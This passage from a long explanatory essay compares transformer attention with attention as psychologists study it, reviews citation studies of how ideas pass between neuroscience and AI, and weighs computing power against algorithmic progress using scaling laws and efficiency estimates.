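Many reinforcement-learning systems still use replay, especially when experience is hard to collect. DreamerV3, which DeepMind's Danijar Hafner and colleagues described in Nature in 2025, trains a model of its world on stored experiences and then practises inside that model, much as Dyna did. But Parr names proximal policy optimization as the most popular method in late 2025, and it normally discards each batch of experience after a few updates. In 2024 Matteo Gallici and colleagues trained a stable variant of the deep Q-network without replay or a target network, using layer normalization and many games run in parallel.

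In language models, replay usually means mixing old text into new training data. In 2022 OpenAI found that training GPT-3 on human preferences made it worse at some standard tests. Mixing in some of the original training text reduced the damage, and worked better than strengthening a penalty that kept the model's outputs close to the old ones. Adam Ibrahim and colleagues reported in 2024 that a training mix with 5% old data was enough when a model moved from one English collection to another, while a move from English to German needed 25%. Combined with changes to the learning rate, replay roughly matched retraining on all the data from scratch and took much less computation. In 2025 Istabrak Abbes and colleagues found that replaying a little old data was a better use of computing power than enlarging the model, but replaying a lot was not.

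Elastic weight consolidation is less convenient at this scale because it has to store an old value and an importance for each of billions of weights. The choice of training method can also reduce forgetting. In 2025 Idan Shenfeld and colleagues at MIT found that language models forget less when they learn a new task by reinforcement learning than by imitating examples. Reinforcement learning starts from answers the model already gives, so it tends to find solutions that change the model's behaviour less.

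## Is the attention in transformers the attention that psychologists study?

Attention, the transformer's central operation, shares its name with something psychologists have studied since the nineteenth century. Huckins accepts that transformers do not obviously resemble brain networks, but writes that they "trace their genealogy to attention research in psychology". If so, transformers may be the most valuable thing AI has taken from the study of the mind.

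### Selection under limited capacity

Psychologists disagree about how to define attention, and in 2019 a group of them published a paper called "No one knows what attention is". But most accounts start from a limit on what the brain can process. In *Attention in Psychology, Neuroscience, and Machine Learning*, Lindsay (2020) defines attention as "the flexible control of limited computational resources".

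Visual search shows the limit. People take longer to find a red vertical bar among other red bars and other vertical bars when there are more bars. *Visual attention* (Woodman, 2026) puts the extra time at 10 to 50 milliseconds per object. In a 1999 experiment, half of the people counting basketball passes in a video failed to notice a person in a gorilla suit walking through the game.

In 1958 Donald Broadbent proposed that the brain has a filter that selects one source of input by a simple feature, such as the pitch of a voice, before working out what the input means. This implied that people would know nothing about the meaning of what they ignore, but in 1959 Neville Moray found that about a third of listeners noticed their own name in a message they were ignoring. Anne Treisman therefore suggested that the filter weakens ignored input rather than blocking it. Others thought that the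 brain recognizes everything and selects only what to remember. Scalp recordings later showed that attention can act early. The brain's response to something at an attended place is already larger 70 to 90 milliseconds after it appears, and signals take about 40 of those milliseconds to reach the visual cortex.

Michael Posner measured attention separately from eye movements. In his cueing task, a person stares at the centre of a screen and presses a button when a target appears to the left or right. On half the trials, an arrow appears a second before the target and points to the correct side 80% of the time. On the other half, there is no hint. People respond fastest after a correct arrow, more slowly without a hint, and slowest after a misleading arrow. The task therefore measures both the speedup from attending to the right place and the slowdown from attending to the wrong one. When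 *Alpha-band fluctuations represent behaviorally relevant excitability changes* repeated the comparison in 2024, the slowdown was nearly twice the speedup.

In single neurons, attention acts roughly like a volume control. Lindsay gives a typical increase in firing of 20 to 30% when an animal attends to the part of the scene that a neuron responds to. Attention also settles competition between objects. Suppose that a neuron fires 60 times a second for a red bar and 20 times for a green one. If both bars are in its receptive field, it fires at a rate somewhere in between, and John Reynolds and colleagues described the result in 1999 as a weighted average:

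response = (w₁r₁ + w₂r₂) / (w₁ + w₂)

With equal weights, the neuron fires 40 times a second. If attending to a bar quadruples its weight, the rate rises to 52 when the animal attends to the red bar and falls to 28 when it attends to the green one. In either case, the neuron responds almost as if the ignored bar were not there.

The signals that change these weights come mostly from elsewhere in the brain. Weak electrical stimulation of the frontal eye field, a region that helps direct the eyes, shifts a monkey's attention without moving its eyes. When a monkey has to remember a target for three seconds before searching for it, neurons that respond most strongly to that target keep firing during the wait.

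### A whole sentence in one vector

Engineers added attention to translation programs to solve a different problem. In 2014 a neural translator consisted of two recurrent networks, which process a sequence one item at a time and carry a state from each step to the next. The first (the encoder) turned the sentence into a vector, a list of numbers, and the second (the decoder) wrote the translation from that vector. The vector had the same length whether the sentence had five words or fifty, and translations got much worse as sentences got longer.

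Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014), in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, kept a separate vector hⱼ for every source word. Before writing word i of the translation, their program gives each source word a score,

eᵢⱼ = a(sᵢ₋₁, hⱼ)

where s is the decoder's current state and a is a small network that learns along with the rest. Softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to one, and the decoder receives the weighted average of the source vectors:

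αᵢⱼ = exp(eᵢⱼ) / Σₖ exp(eᵢₖ)
cᵢ = Σⱼ αᵢⱼhⱼ

One can read αᵢⱼ as the probability that output word i translates source word j. Matching words like this, called "alignment", had been a standard part of statistical translation since IBM's work in the early 1990s. The older systems treated the alignment as a hidden variable, whereas a weighted average has a gradient, so backpropagation could train the alignment and the translation together. The average also lets an output word depend on more than one source word. For example, translating "the man" as "l'homme" requires information from "man" as well as "the", since the form of the French article depends on the noun.

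Bahdanau and his colleagues trained their networks on English and French sentences of up to 30 or up to 50 words. The BLEU score measures how much a translation overlaps with human ones, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| System | All test sentences | Sentences with only known words |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No attention, up to 30 words | 13.93 | 24.19 |
| Attention, up to 30 words | 21.50 | 31.44 |
| No attention, up to 50 words | 17.82 | 26.71 |
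| Attention, up to 50 words | 26.75 | 34.16 |
| Same, with longer training | 28.45 | 36.15 |
| Moses, a conventional statistical system | 33.30 | 35.63 |

The network with attention trained on sentences of up to 50 words did no worse on sentences of 50 words or more, while the scores of networks without attention fell steeply as sentences got longer. In one long sentence about a doctor's right to admit patients, the network without attention started well but translated "based on his status as a health care worker" as "based on his state of health", while the network with attention translated it correctly.

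### Where the name came from

Dzmitry Bahdanau described the origin of the idea in an email that the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy published in December 2024. He was an intern in Yoshua Bengio's laboratory and wanted to get rid of the single vector. He first thought of using two cursors, one moving through the source sentence and one through the translation, but this was too hard to finish in the five weeks he had left. He tried moving the cursors in step, which worked but seemed inelegant. Then he thought of letting the decoder learn where to put the cursor in the source sentence. He said this was "sort of inspired" by translation exercises at school, in which his gaze moved back and forth between the two texts.

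Bahdanau called the network RNNsearch. According to him, Bengio added the word "attention" in one of the last passes over the paper. Bahdanau remembered it going into the conclusion, but the published text uses it only in one paragraph about the decoder. Elsewhere, the paper describes searching and aligning, which supports his account that the name came late. It cites no studies of human attention.

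The word "attention" was already in use in machine learning. Turing Post's (2024) history of the term mentions a rival claim by Juergen Schmidhuber. In the early 1990s he designed systems in which one neural network quickly changes the weights of another, and in 1993 he described them as learning "internal spotlights of attention". In 2021 he and his colleagues showed that his method is equivalent to a transformer's attention without the softmax.

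### Networks that imitated gaze

Three months before Bahdanau's paper, Mnih, Heess and colleagues at DeepMind published a network that did draw on research into human attention. Their paper, *Recurrent Models of Visual Attention* (2014), cites studies of eye movements as an inspiration. People see fine detail only at the centre of their gaze, so they look at one part of a scene after another and combine what they find.

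Their network worked similarly. At each step it received a "glimpse", a small, sharp patch of the image plus larger patches around the same point, shrunk to the same size. A recurrent network combined the glimpse with earlier ones and chose where to look next. This choice was partly random and had no gradient, so Mnih and colleagues trained it by reinforcement learning. A correct answer earned a reward of 1, and training made choices more likely when they led to a higher reward than expected.

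"Recurrent Models of Visual Attention" tested its network on digits placed at random in a larger image among fragments of other digits. On images of 100 by 100 pixels, the network misclassified 10.8% after eight glimpses, against 16.5% for a small convolutional network with about as many parameters. A larger image did not require more computation per glimpse. The network also learned to follow a falling ball in a simple game, though it was rewarded only for catching the ball.

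Lindsay thinks that vision is where artificial attention comes closest to biological attention, and sees this network's glimpses as equivalent to eye movements. *Attention Mechanisms in Computer Vision* (2021) describes a successor that could recognize several objects in turn and used a blurred view of the whole image to choose its first glimpse.

But most researchers turned to "soft" attention, which takes a weighted average over the whole image, as Bahdanau's network did over a sentence. In 2015 Kelvin Xu and colleagues, including Cho and Bengio, tried both kinds in a program that captioned pictures. Choosing one place at a time worked slightly better but was harder to train. Ordinary backpropagation can train soft attention, and graphics chips can process all parts of an image at once, so there was little reason to look at them in turn. Something like gaze came back in April 2025, when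 OpenAI released models that crop and zoom in on parts of a picture while reasoning about it. They do this with image-editing tools, not through a design based on the eye.

### One query and three keys

Bahdanau's network still used recurrence, which is slow because each step has to wait for the one before. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, removed the recurrence and kept the attention. In their transformer, the words of a sentence also attend to one another ("self-attention"). The program multiplies each word's vector by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value. It then compares a word's query with every key and uses the results to average the values:

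output = Σ softmax(q·k / √d) × v

Here q·k is the sum of the products of matching numbers in the two vectors, and d is how many numbers each contains. Take the sentence "The cat left the mat because it was hungry". Suppose that the query for "it" is (2, 0, 1, 1), so that √d is 2, and consider just three of the keys:

| Word | Key | q·k | Divided by 2 | Weight | Value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
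| cat | (2, 1, 1, 1) | 6 | 3 | 70.5% | (10, 0) |
| mat | (1, 0, 1, 1) | 4 | 2 | 25.9% | (0, 10) |
| left | (0, 2, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 3.5% | (0, 0) |

The output is about (7.1, 2.6), so the new vector for "it" mostly contains information about the cat. Without the division by √d, "cat" would get 88% of the weight and "left" only 0.2%. With longer vectors, the scores spread out further, one word gets nearly all the weight, and the gradients become too small for learning. Vaswani and his colleagues introduced the division to prevent this.

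Each layer runs several sets of queries, keys and values, called heads, in parallel. The original transformer had eight heads per layer, and using only one lowered its BLEU score by 0.9. Attention by itself ignores word order, so the program also adds a signal to each word's vector to mark the word's position. After three and a half days of training on eight graphics chips, the largest version scored 28.4 BLEU on English-to-German translation, over two points more than any earlier system.

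Vaswani and his colleagues gave only computational reasons for using self-attention. With self-attention, a computer can process every word at once, and information can pass between two distant words in a single step, whereas in a recurrent network it has to pass through all the words between them. None of their paper's 40 references is to psychology or neuroscience.

### A statistical relative

Statisticians have used much the same formula since 1964, when Elizbar Nadaraya and Geoffrey Watson independently proposed what is now called kernel regression. To estimate an unknown quantity y at a point x, it averages the known values and gives more weight to those from similar points:

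y = Σ K(x, xⱼ)yⱼ / Σ K(x, xⱼ)

An estate agent does something similar when pricing a house from recent sales of houses like it. K is the kernel, a function that measures similarity. *Hyperbolic Attention Networks* (2018) writes transformer attention in the same form, with exp(q·k/√d) as the similarity and the sum of these terms as the divisor. The query replaces x, the keys replace the known points, and the values replace y.

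The link is closest with the most common kernel, a bell curve in the distance between two points:

K = exp(−|q − k|² / 2√d)

Since |q − k|² = |q|² + |k|² − 2q·k, the kernel contains the factor exp(q·k/√d) and two others that depend only on the lengths of q and k. If all the keys have the same length, those two factors cancel in the division, leaving exactly the transformer's weights. The main difference is that a transformer learns what counts as similar.

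Vaswani and his colleagues do not cite kernel regression either, so the formula alone doesn't show where they got the idea, and neither does the match with modern Hopfield networks. A more direct link is Alex Graves's 2013 program for generating handwriting, which used bell curves to weight the letters it was copying. Bahdanau and his colleagues cited it as a similar approach, but Graves's weights could only move forwards along the text, and translation often has to reorder words.

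### How the two kinds of attention differ

The clearest difference is in capacity. People need attention because they can't process everything. Zhao, Xu and Gao (2024), in *From Cognition to Computation*, point out that a transformer with enough computing power processes its whole input in parallel, so its attention serves to take account of context rather than to cope with a limit. Bahdanau's network fits the psychological definition better, because all the information its decoder received about the source sentence at each step had to fit into one average.

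Softmax makes words compete, since their weights must add up to one, but the competition is optional. *Hyperbolic Attention Networks* also tried a function that scores each item separately, on the grounds that competition makes no sense for some tasks. Transformers do have limits in practice. In 2023 Nelson Liu and colleagues found that language models often made poor use of information in the middle of a long text, though the attention formula doesn't require this.

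Transformers and brains also seem to differ in where selection happens. A transformer selects in every layer, while psychologists argued for decades over whether the brain selects early or late. *Brain-AI convergence* suggests that the cortex may also select at every level, which would explain why the stage of selection seems to change with the task. This fits Woodman's report that attention affects neurons in every visual area of the cortex. If the suggestion is right, neuroscience will have gained an idea from AI.

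The two also differ in what controls them. A person can decide to look for yellow things, and brain areas such as the frontal eye field then bias the visual system. Lindsay sees no obvious equivalent in self-attention, and thinks self-attention is closest to what psychologists call priming, in which people recognize "doctor" faster after reading "hospital". This was fair in 2020 but is less fair for current language models. If a user asks a model to find the dates in a document, the request is part of the text, so it can change the queries for later words and therefore what those words attend to. But the transformer has no separate part that sets the goal. *From generative AI to the brain* (2025) counts this in the transformer's favour and argues that neuroscientists should stop studying the effects of attention signals separately from how the brain produces them.

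Attention reduces the brain's work, but in a transformer it can become the largest part of the computation. With n words and vectors of d numbers, a layer of self-attention needs about n²d operations and a recurrent layer about nd². If d = 512, self-attention needs about one-seventeenth as many operations as a recurrent layer for a 30-word sentence, but almost 200 times as many for a text of 100,000 words. Engineers have responded by making transformers more selective. In September 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that quickly scores all the earlier words and word fragments and applies full attention only to the 2,048 with the highest scores. This is quite like Broadbent's filter, but DeepSeek did it to reduce computation.

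### Does the link go beyond the name?

Many engineering papers assume that attention in transformers is the attention psychologists study. *Double Attention* (2025) describes self-attention as inspired by human attention, but criticizes it for wasting effort comparing each pixel with all the others, while people concentrate on the regions that interest them. An essay in The Transmitter, *The brain holds no exclusive rights on how to create intelligence*, argues instead that transformers measure how strongly words are related, which is not what most cognitive neuroscientists mean by attention. It adds that the method multiplies two sets of activities together, which is awkward for neurons to do.

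The essay is right about the meaning of the word, but its point about neurons is weaker. When attention raises a neuron's firing by a quarter, something in the brain is multiplying one signal by another. Reynolds's formula for two objects is also a weighted average, like the transformer's. The two kinds of attention sometimes solve the same problem. Lindsay notes that readers look back through a text to find what a pronoun refers to, and Vaswani and his colleagues found attention heads that seemed to do this for the word "its". These similarities are signs of convergence at most. *Through the Looking Glass* warns that the match between a model's attention and readers' gaze varies with the model and the layer, and that a match need not mean the mechanisms are the same.

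Huckins's sentence is mostly wrong about where transformers came from. They developed from Bahdanau's network, which drew on earlier work in machine translation and handwriting, and nobody involved is known to have used a finding about human attention. Bahdanau did think of his own eyes moving between two texts, but he knew about that from school, not from the work of Broadbent or Posner. Bengio may have known the psychology when he chose the name, but by then the network already worked. Mnih and his colleagues did build a network on the psychological research, but most engineers gave up that design.

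Someone would probably have found the mechanism soon anyway. In October 2014 Graves and two colleagues at DeepMind published the neural Turing machine, a network that retrieves vectors from a separate memory by comparing them with a query and taking a weighted average. Bahdanau called it exactly the same idea, reached for different reasons. Psychology has a better claim to credit for this design, because Graves and his colleagues compared it at length with theories of human working memory, but the transformer paper does not cite the neural Turing machine paper.

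## What do citation records show about the flow of ideas?

"Attention Is All You Need", the paper that introduced the transformer, cites no psychology or neuroscience. One reference list is weak evidence of how ideas move between fields, but databases now hold billions of references, so researchers can count how often AI papers cite work on the brain and how often neuroscientists cite AI.

To make such a count, they first have to decide which papers belong to which field. They can go by the journal, by keywords in the title and abstract, or by the verdict of a program trained to label papers. Then they count the references that cross the border in each direction. The two directions have to stay separate, because an AI paper that cites a study of the hippocampus may have taken an idea from it, while a hippocampus study that cites an AI program has probably just used the program. Finally, they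 have to allow for the growth of both fields, which can change the result completely. Here is an invented example:

| | Earlier year | Later year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI papers | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| AI papers that cite neuroscience | 100 (10%) | 400 (4%) |
| Neuroscience papers | 5,000 | 8,000 |
| Neuroscience papers that cite AI | 50 (1%) | 800 (10%) |

The number of AI papers that cite neuroscience has quadrupled, but their share of all AI papers has fallen by more than half, so the trend depends on which measure is used. Both the number and the share of neuroscience papers that cite AI have risen. But there are now ten times as many AI papers to cite, so the share would rise about tenfold even if neuroscientists were no more likely to cite a typical AI paper than before.

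Labelling errors matter most when few references are to the other field. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 references in AI papers are to neuroscience, and that the labelling program identifies all of them but also mislabels 2% of the other 9,900 as neuroscience. It will count 298 references to neuroscience, about two-thirds of them wrongly.

### What AI papers cite

*The evolution of citation graphs in artificial intelligence research* (Frank, Wang and colleagues, 2019) tracks AI papers from 1950 onwards. Early AI researchers often cited philosophy, geography and art, whereas recent ones mostly cite mathematics and computer science. The surprising presence of geography may partly reflect how the database labels papers. Iyad Rahwan, one of the study's authors, adds in a summary titled *evolution of AI* that AI has come to rely less on psychology and cognitive science.

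Two studies of single journals show AI and psychology moving apart. *The Import and Export of Cognitive Science* (2009) counted 442 citations to the journal *Cognitive Science* in 1988, two years after the *Parallel Distributed Processing* volumes came out. Of these, 111 came from AI journals, slightly more than from journals on cognition. *Cognitive Science* and the journal *Artificial Intelligence* both started in the 1970s as interdisciplinary projects with much the same subject matter. By 2011, according to *Interdisciplinarity at the Journal and Specialty Level* (2012), *Cognitive Science* was firmly among the psychology journals and *Artificial Intelligence* among the AI journals.

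A journal's name is a rough guide to its contents, though. *Cognitive Science* published the main paper on Boltzmann machines in 1985, so some of those 111 citations may have come from AI researchers citing one another.

The most detailed figures are for natural language processing, the field that produced large language models. *We are Who We Cite* (Wahle, Ruas and colleagues, 2023) traced 3.1 million citations from about 77,000 papers in this field, using a program that labelled papers by discipline with 86% accuracy. Computer science received 81.8% of the citations, linguistics 7.6%, mathematics 2.8% and psychology 2.6%. Across all 23 fields compared, psychology received an average of about 7.6% of citations, but that includes psychology's citations of itself. Neuroscience was not one of the 23 fields, so citations of it would be scattered among medicine, biology and psychology.

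Wahle and colleagues also found that the chance of two randomly picked citations from the field going to different disciplines fell from 58% in 1980 to 31% in 2022. Psychology's share of the citations outside computer science grew, but those citations shrank from about 46% of the total in 1990 to 17% in 2020. A discipline therefore had to nearly triple its share of them to keep its share of the total. Wahle and colleagues think psychology gained because more programs now deal with emotion, behaviour and well-being. If so, language researchers were citing psychology for the subjects their programs deal with, which is not evidence that psychologists suggested how to build them.

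### Duarte's analysis and two replies

Renato Duarte's citation analysis, published in The Transmitter on 26 October 2026, covers citations between neuroscience and AI in both directions. Duarte concludes that the connection is real and growing, but narrow and largely made up of tools. Neuroscience draws mostly tools from AI, while much of what AI draws from neuroscience is classical concepts.

Neuroscientists' citations of AI work are better evidence of influence than AI researchers' citations of neuroscience. A neuroscientist who uses a neural network to track a mouse's movements on video is expected to cite it, and the citation shows that she used it. An AI researcher who cites Hebb's 1949 book may have got an idea from it, or may only be acknowledging the field's history.

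Duarte's finding about classical concepts agrees with the history of methods such as the threshold unit and the convolutional network, which drew on physiology that is now over 60 years old. Elastic weight consolidation is an exception, since it drew on newer research. If AI researchers mostly cite old ideas, a growing number of citations does not mean new findings about the brain are reaching them.

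The Transmitter also published two commentaries. One argues that the rising absolute number of AI papers inspired by neuroscience shows substantial influence, and that many design choices in current AI tools parallel properties attributed to the brain. The argument about absolute numbers is partly right. In the invented example, the ideas in the 400 later papers are no less useful because 9,600 other papers ignore neuroscience. Rapid growth in applied work would also reduce the share of papers citing almost any older source of ideas, including statistics. But the share is a better measure of how much AI depends on neuroscience. The parallels are weaker evidence than the citations, since engineers arrived at some of these design choices, such as layer normalization, independently.

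The other commentary argues that citation graphs may underestimate neuroscience's influence, and suggests tracing the people who carried ideas between the fields, which it describes as a less quantitative method. Citations probably miss some such influence, since a researcher has no reason to cite what she absorbed as a student. But this also makes the missing influence hard to measure.

### AI inside neuroscience

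*Epistemic integration and social segregation of AI in neuroscience* (Fontaine, Gargiulo and colleagues, 2023) uses a much larger collection of papers, but it mainly measures the opposite direction, the spread of AI into neuroscience. It covers papers published in 421 neuroscience journals between 1970 and 2019 that had at least ten references and ten citations. A paper counted as AI-related if its title or abstract contained a term from a list of AI keywords. This gave 26,374 AI-related papers and 829,317 others, so AI made up about 3% of the total. Its share began to grow at the end of the 1980s, levelled off around 1995, and then climbed quickly from 2007 to about 10%.

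Fontaine and colleagues then ranked the disciplines that each group of papers cited. Both groups relied on subjects such as biochemistry, physiology, clinical neurology and psychology. The AI-related papers also drew heavily on computer science, physics, statistics and engineering, which set them further apart from the rest of neuroscience after the 1980s. Of 886,074 authors, only 5,400 had AI terms in at least half of their papers. The authors who did the most AI work in neuroscience had typically trained in technical subjects before moving into neuroscience, and AI researchers became increasingly isolated in the network of co-authors.

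Their ranking of the disciplines that cited each group does bear on what AI takes from neuroscience. Since the 1980s, computer science and engineering have ranked higher among the disciplines citing the AI-related papers than among those citing the rest. So when computer scientists cite neuroscience journals, they seem to favour papers that already use their own methods. But a ranking doesn't show the number of citations, and the rest outnumber the AI-related papers by more than 30 to 1, so computer scientists may still cite them more often in total.

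In a follow-up, *A Dynamical Cartography of the Epistemic Diffusion of Artificial Intelligence in Neuroscience*, Fontaine (2025) asked whether AI methods spread within neuroscience after entering the field. A language model converted the titles and abstracts of 855,691 papers into numbers, which another program used to place the papers on a flat map, with similar papers close together. Three of the map's nine regions held about 83% of the AI-related papers: brain networks and neurological disorders (36.1%), the biology of the central nervous system (24.1%), and the mathematics and computing behind neural-network AI (22.5%).

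Fontaine measured how widely other researchers took up a paper by how far away on the map the papers citing it were:

spread = √(mean of d²) / D

Here d is the distance to each citing paper, and D is the distance to the farthest paper on the map. If three papers cite a paper from distances of 1, 2 and 2, and D is 10, its spread is √3/10, or about 0.17. In 1989, soon after backpropagation became popular, AI-related papers spread further than other papers, but since the early 1990s they have mostly spread less. Their spread dropped sharply between 2014 and 2016, when deep learning was becoming popular across the sciences, while the spread of other papers kept growing. The measure is rough because such maps preserve short distances better than long ones. Fontaine concludes that AI methods largely stay in the subfields where they arise, which fits Duarte's description of a narrow connection made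 up mostly of tools.

These data end before ChatGPT, but more recent counts show rapid growth. The Emerging Technology Observatory lists 3,993 English-language articles from 2019 to 2024 that combine AI with neuroscience and have an author in India, where annual output grew by 254%. The United States had 2,868 articles and its output grew by 57%, while China had 2,839 and grew by 144%. But we can't tell from these totals which field learned from the other, because an article about a program that analyzes brain scans counts the same as one about a program modelled on the cortex.

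### What a reference cannot settle

Some papers cite neuroscience research that did not shape their methods. DeepMind first cited research on the hippocampus for its Atari player's experience replay in 2015, two years after publishing the method. Someone counting citations would still take that reference as evidence that an idea passed from neuroscience to AI.

Some ideas are so familiar that people no longer cite them, which the sociologist Robert Merton called "obliteration by incorporation". An engineer who builds a network of weighted sums doesn't cite McCulloch and Pitts, and one who uses a convolutional layer may cite LeCun but not Fukushima or Hubel and Wiesel. Following the chain of references back is of limited help, because almost any two papers are connected after enough steps.

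Citations may be becoming a less complete record of older influences, since researchers in many fields now cite older work less than they used to. *Citation Amnesia* (Wahle, Ruas and colleagues, 2024) examined about 240 million papers from 20 fields and found that the typical age of cited work had fallen from its peak by 5.5% in machine learning and 12.8% in natural language processing. The growing number of new papers did not directly explain the decline. Citations therefore probably understate classical neuroscience's contribution to AI. But they also understate the contribution of mathematics, since people who use backpropagation don't cite a source for the chain rule.

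How researchers classify papers can also create the appearance of a debt to neuroscience or hide a real one. Fontaine and colleagues quote the broad definition used by Hassabis and his colleagues, under which a reference to a conditioning experiment counts as a reference to brain research. Some engineering papers can count as neuroscience too. Fontaine and colleagues point out that one database they used files the journal Neurocomputing under both neuroscience and computer science, while another files it only under computer science. Neural Computation also covers both fields. It published LeCun's 1989 zip-code network and the 2006 paper on deep belief nets, so researchers who treat it as a neuroscience journal would count references to either paper as AI borrowing from neuroscience.

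Finally, much AI research never reaches the journals. Fontaine and colleagues left out conference papers and preprints, which make up much of AI researchers' published work. According to Frank's *The evolution of AI research and the study of its social implications*, companies have also replaced universities as the central hubs of AI research. Companies don't publish everything. OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4, for example, gave no details of the model's architecture or training method, so companies could be using findings about the brain without saying so. But DeepSeek and others publish the designs of their open-weight models, which perform nearly as well as the best closed ones. Those designs consist mostly of familiar parts such as attention, gated units and normalization, so it seems unlikely that companies are relying heavily on recent neuroscience without disclosing it.

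## How much progress came from scale and engineering?

Researchers rarely cite the computers they use, so citation records omit what may be the largest cause of AI's progress. Computing power, data and engineering could explain most of that progress even if the idea of a neural network came from the brain.

### The bitter lesson

Richard Sutton, who developed temporal-difference learning with Andrew Barto, made the best-known case for computing power in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). He argued that during 70 years of AI research, general methods that use growing computing power have beaten methods built on human knowledge "by a large margin".

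He gave four examples. Most computer-chess researchers tried to build in an understanding of the game, but the program that beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997 relied on massive search. About 20 years later, Go programs succeeded by using search and learning to judge positions by playing against themselves. In a speech-recognition contest in the 1970s, entries with built-in knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract lost to statistical models that did much more computation. Vision researchers wrote programs that looked for hand-chosen features, such as edges or cylinders, but modern networks don't use features chosen by hand.

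Sutton's premise is that computation keeps getting exponentially cheaper, while researchers work as if the amount were fixed. Built-in knowledge helps for the length of a typical project, so it is tempting. Later it stops helping, and may get in the way, because it complicates the program. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, cite an estimate that the computation used to train notable models grew 4.1-fold a year. At that rate, a trick that cuts the computation needed by 90% is worth only about 20 months of growth. (Bigger budgets drove this growth as well as cheaper chips.)

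Sutton concluded that researchers should build into AI systems only methods for discovering things, and he named search and learning as two methods that seem to scale without limit.

Sutton's lesson applies to human knowledge of every kind, not just knowledge of the brain. He complained that researchers tried to make systems work the way they thought their own minds worked, which is a criticism of introspection more than of neuroscience. Animals also learn, and some appear to search by considering possible actions before they act. Building in a rule for how synapses learn would therefore be consistent with Sutton's advice, but copying what a brain has already learned, such as the features a cat's visual cortex detects, would not.

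### Scaling laws

Scaling laws describe how a network's loss falls as its size, its training data and the computation grow. Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published influential ones for language models in 2020. Two years later, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted this formula to several hundred training runs:

L = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

L is the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the next token (a word or word fragment). N is the number of weights, and D is the number of tokens in the training data. The 1.69 is the loss that would remain with unlimited weights and training data, because text is partly unpredictable.

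DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion weights and was trained on 300 billion tokens. The formula predicts a loss of 1.99 for it, of which 0.25 comes from the limited data. Training takes about 6 × N × D arithmetic operations, so a network a quarter the size can be trained on about four times as much text with the same amount of computation. Hoffmann and colleagues built one, called Chinchilla, with 70 billion weights and 1.4 trillion tokens of training text. Its predicted loss is 1.94, and it beat Gopher on most tests. Kaplan and colleagues had recommended using most additional computation for larger networks, which turned out to be poor advice.

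Later researchers disputed Hoffmann's exact constants, but the general pattern has held up. Improvement is predictable but expensive, because halving the part of the loss due to limited data takes about 12 times as much data. The formula comes entirely from measurements of training runs, and it gave companies a reason to pay for much larger runs.

Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, still holds a view close to Sutton's. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), he writes that AI developers' methods are mostly "harnessing" intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a very large body of data.

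### How much came from better algorithms?

To compare the contributions of algorithms and computing power, researchers measure how much less computation a newer method needs to reach the same result. If it needs a third as much, the efficiency gain is threefold. A 2024 estimate put the total gain in language models between 2012 and 2023 at about 22,000-fold. According to Gundlach and colleagues, computation grew about ten-million-fold over a similar period. By these estimates, algorithms account for a little over a third of the combined improvement, measured in powers of ten.

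A more recent estimate is based on test scores. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 models and 38 tests on a single scale. Each model has a capability C and each test a difficulty, and a model scores 50% when the two are equal. They then assumed

C = k ln F + b

where F is the number of operations used in training, k is how much capability rises with computation, and b is the quality of the algorithms and data. To find k, they compared models of different sizes that shared the same recipe, and got 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year. The computation needed for a given capability therefore fell each year by a factor of

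e^(0.297/0.168) ≈ 6

This figure is very uncertain because k comes from only three families of Meta's Llama models. The gain is 4-fold a year for one family, 5-fold for another and 20-fold for the third. With statistical error included, the range is 1- to 50-fold.

Other estimates are similar. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three, which imply that the computation needed halves every six to eight months, a gain of about three- to fourfold a year. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* guesses tenfold a year, with a likely range of 2 to 50, after trying to account for the further training a model gets once it has learned to predict text. But the agreement may be partly luck. The Epoch AI essay describes one critic's argument that the growth rate in the 2024 study could be up to nine times too high, because it assumed that all laboratories had equally good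 methods at any given time.

Anthropic knows its own training costs, so its account carries some weight. In December 2026, its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, published the company's pretraining loss figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. This loss measures only how well a model predicts text before any reinforcement learning (Kaplan, 2026). According to 机器之心's report on the article, *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), Kaplan wrote that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in capability over the past few years. Most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train.

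The report also gives figures for OpenAI's models on Anthropic's index of capability:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o, o1 and o3 were almost equally good at predicting text. The gains of o1 and o3 came mainly from reinforcement learning and from reasoning at length before answering. GPT-4.5 predicted text better than all three but scored lower than o1 and o3. Consistent with this, Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best scores began rising almost twice as fast in April 2024, roughly when companies turned to reasoning models.

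These figures are strong evidence against the view that computing power accounts for nearly all the progress. But Kaplan also called computation perhaps the most important resource for AI research, since laboratories need it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. Counting only the operations in a final training run leaves out the many trial runs researchers used to find the better algorithm. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) found that OpenAI's pretraining loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than before, but better data, better algorithms or more computation could each produce such a drop.

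### A few large changes, and better data

Gundlach and colleagues tried to find out which inventions produced the 22,000-fold gain by training small language models and changing one component at a time. Newer activation functions and ways of marking word order helped slightly. Normalization and better optimizers, the methods that turn gradients into changes in the weights, helped more, but each gave less than a twofold gain. The gains also overlapped. Multiplied together, along with the gain from switching to the transformer, they would give a 21.7-fold improvement over an LSTM, the recurrent network that was standard before 2017, but the measured improvement was 7.9-fold.

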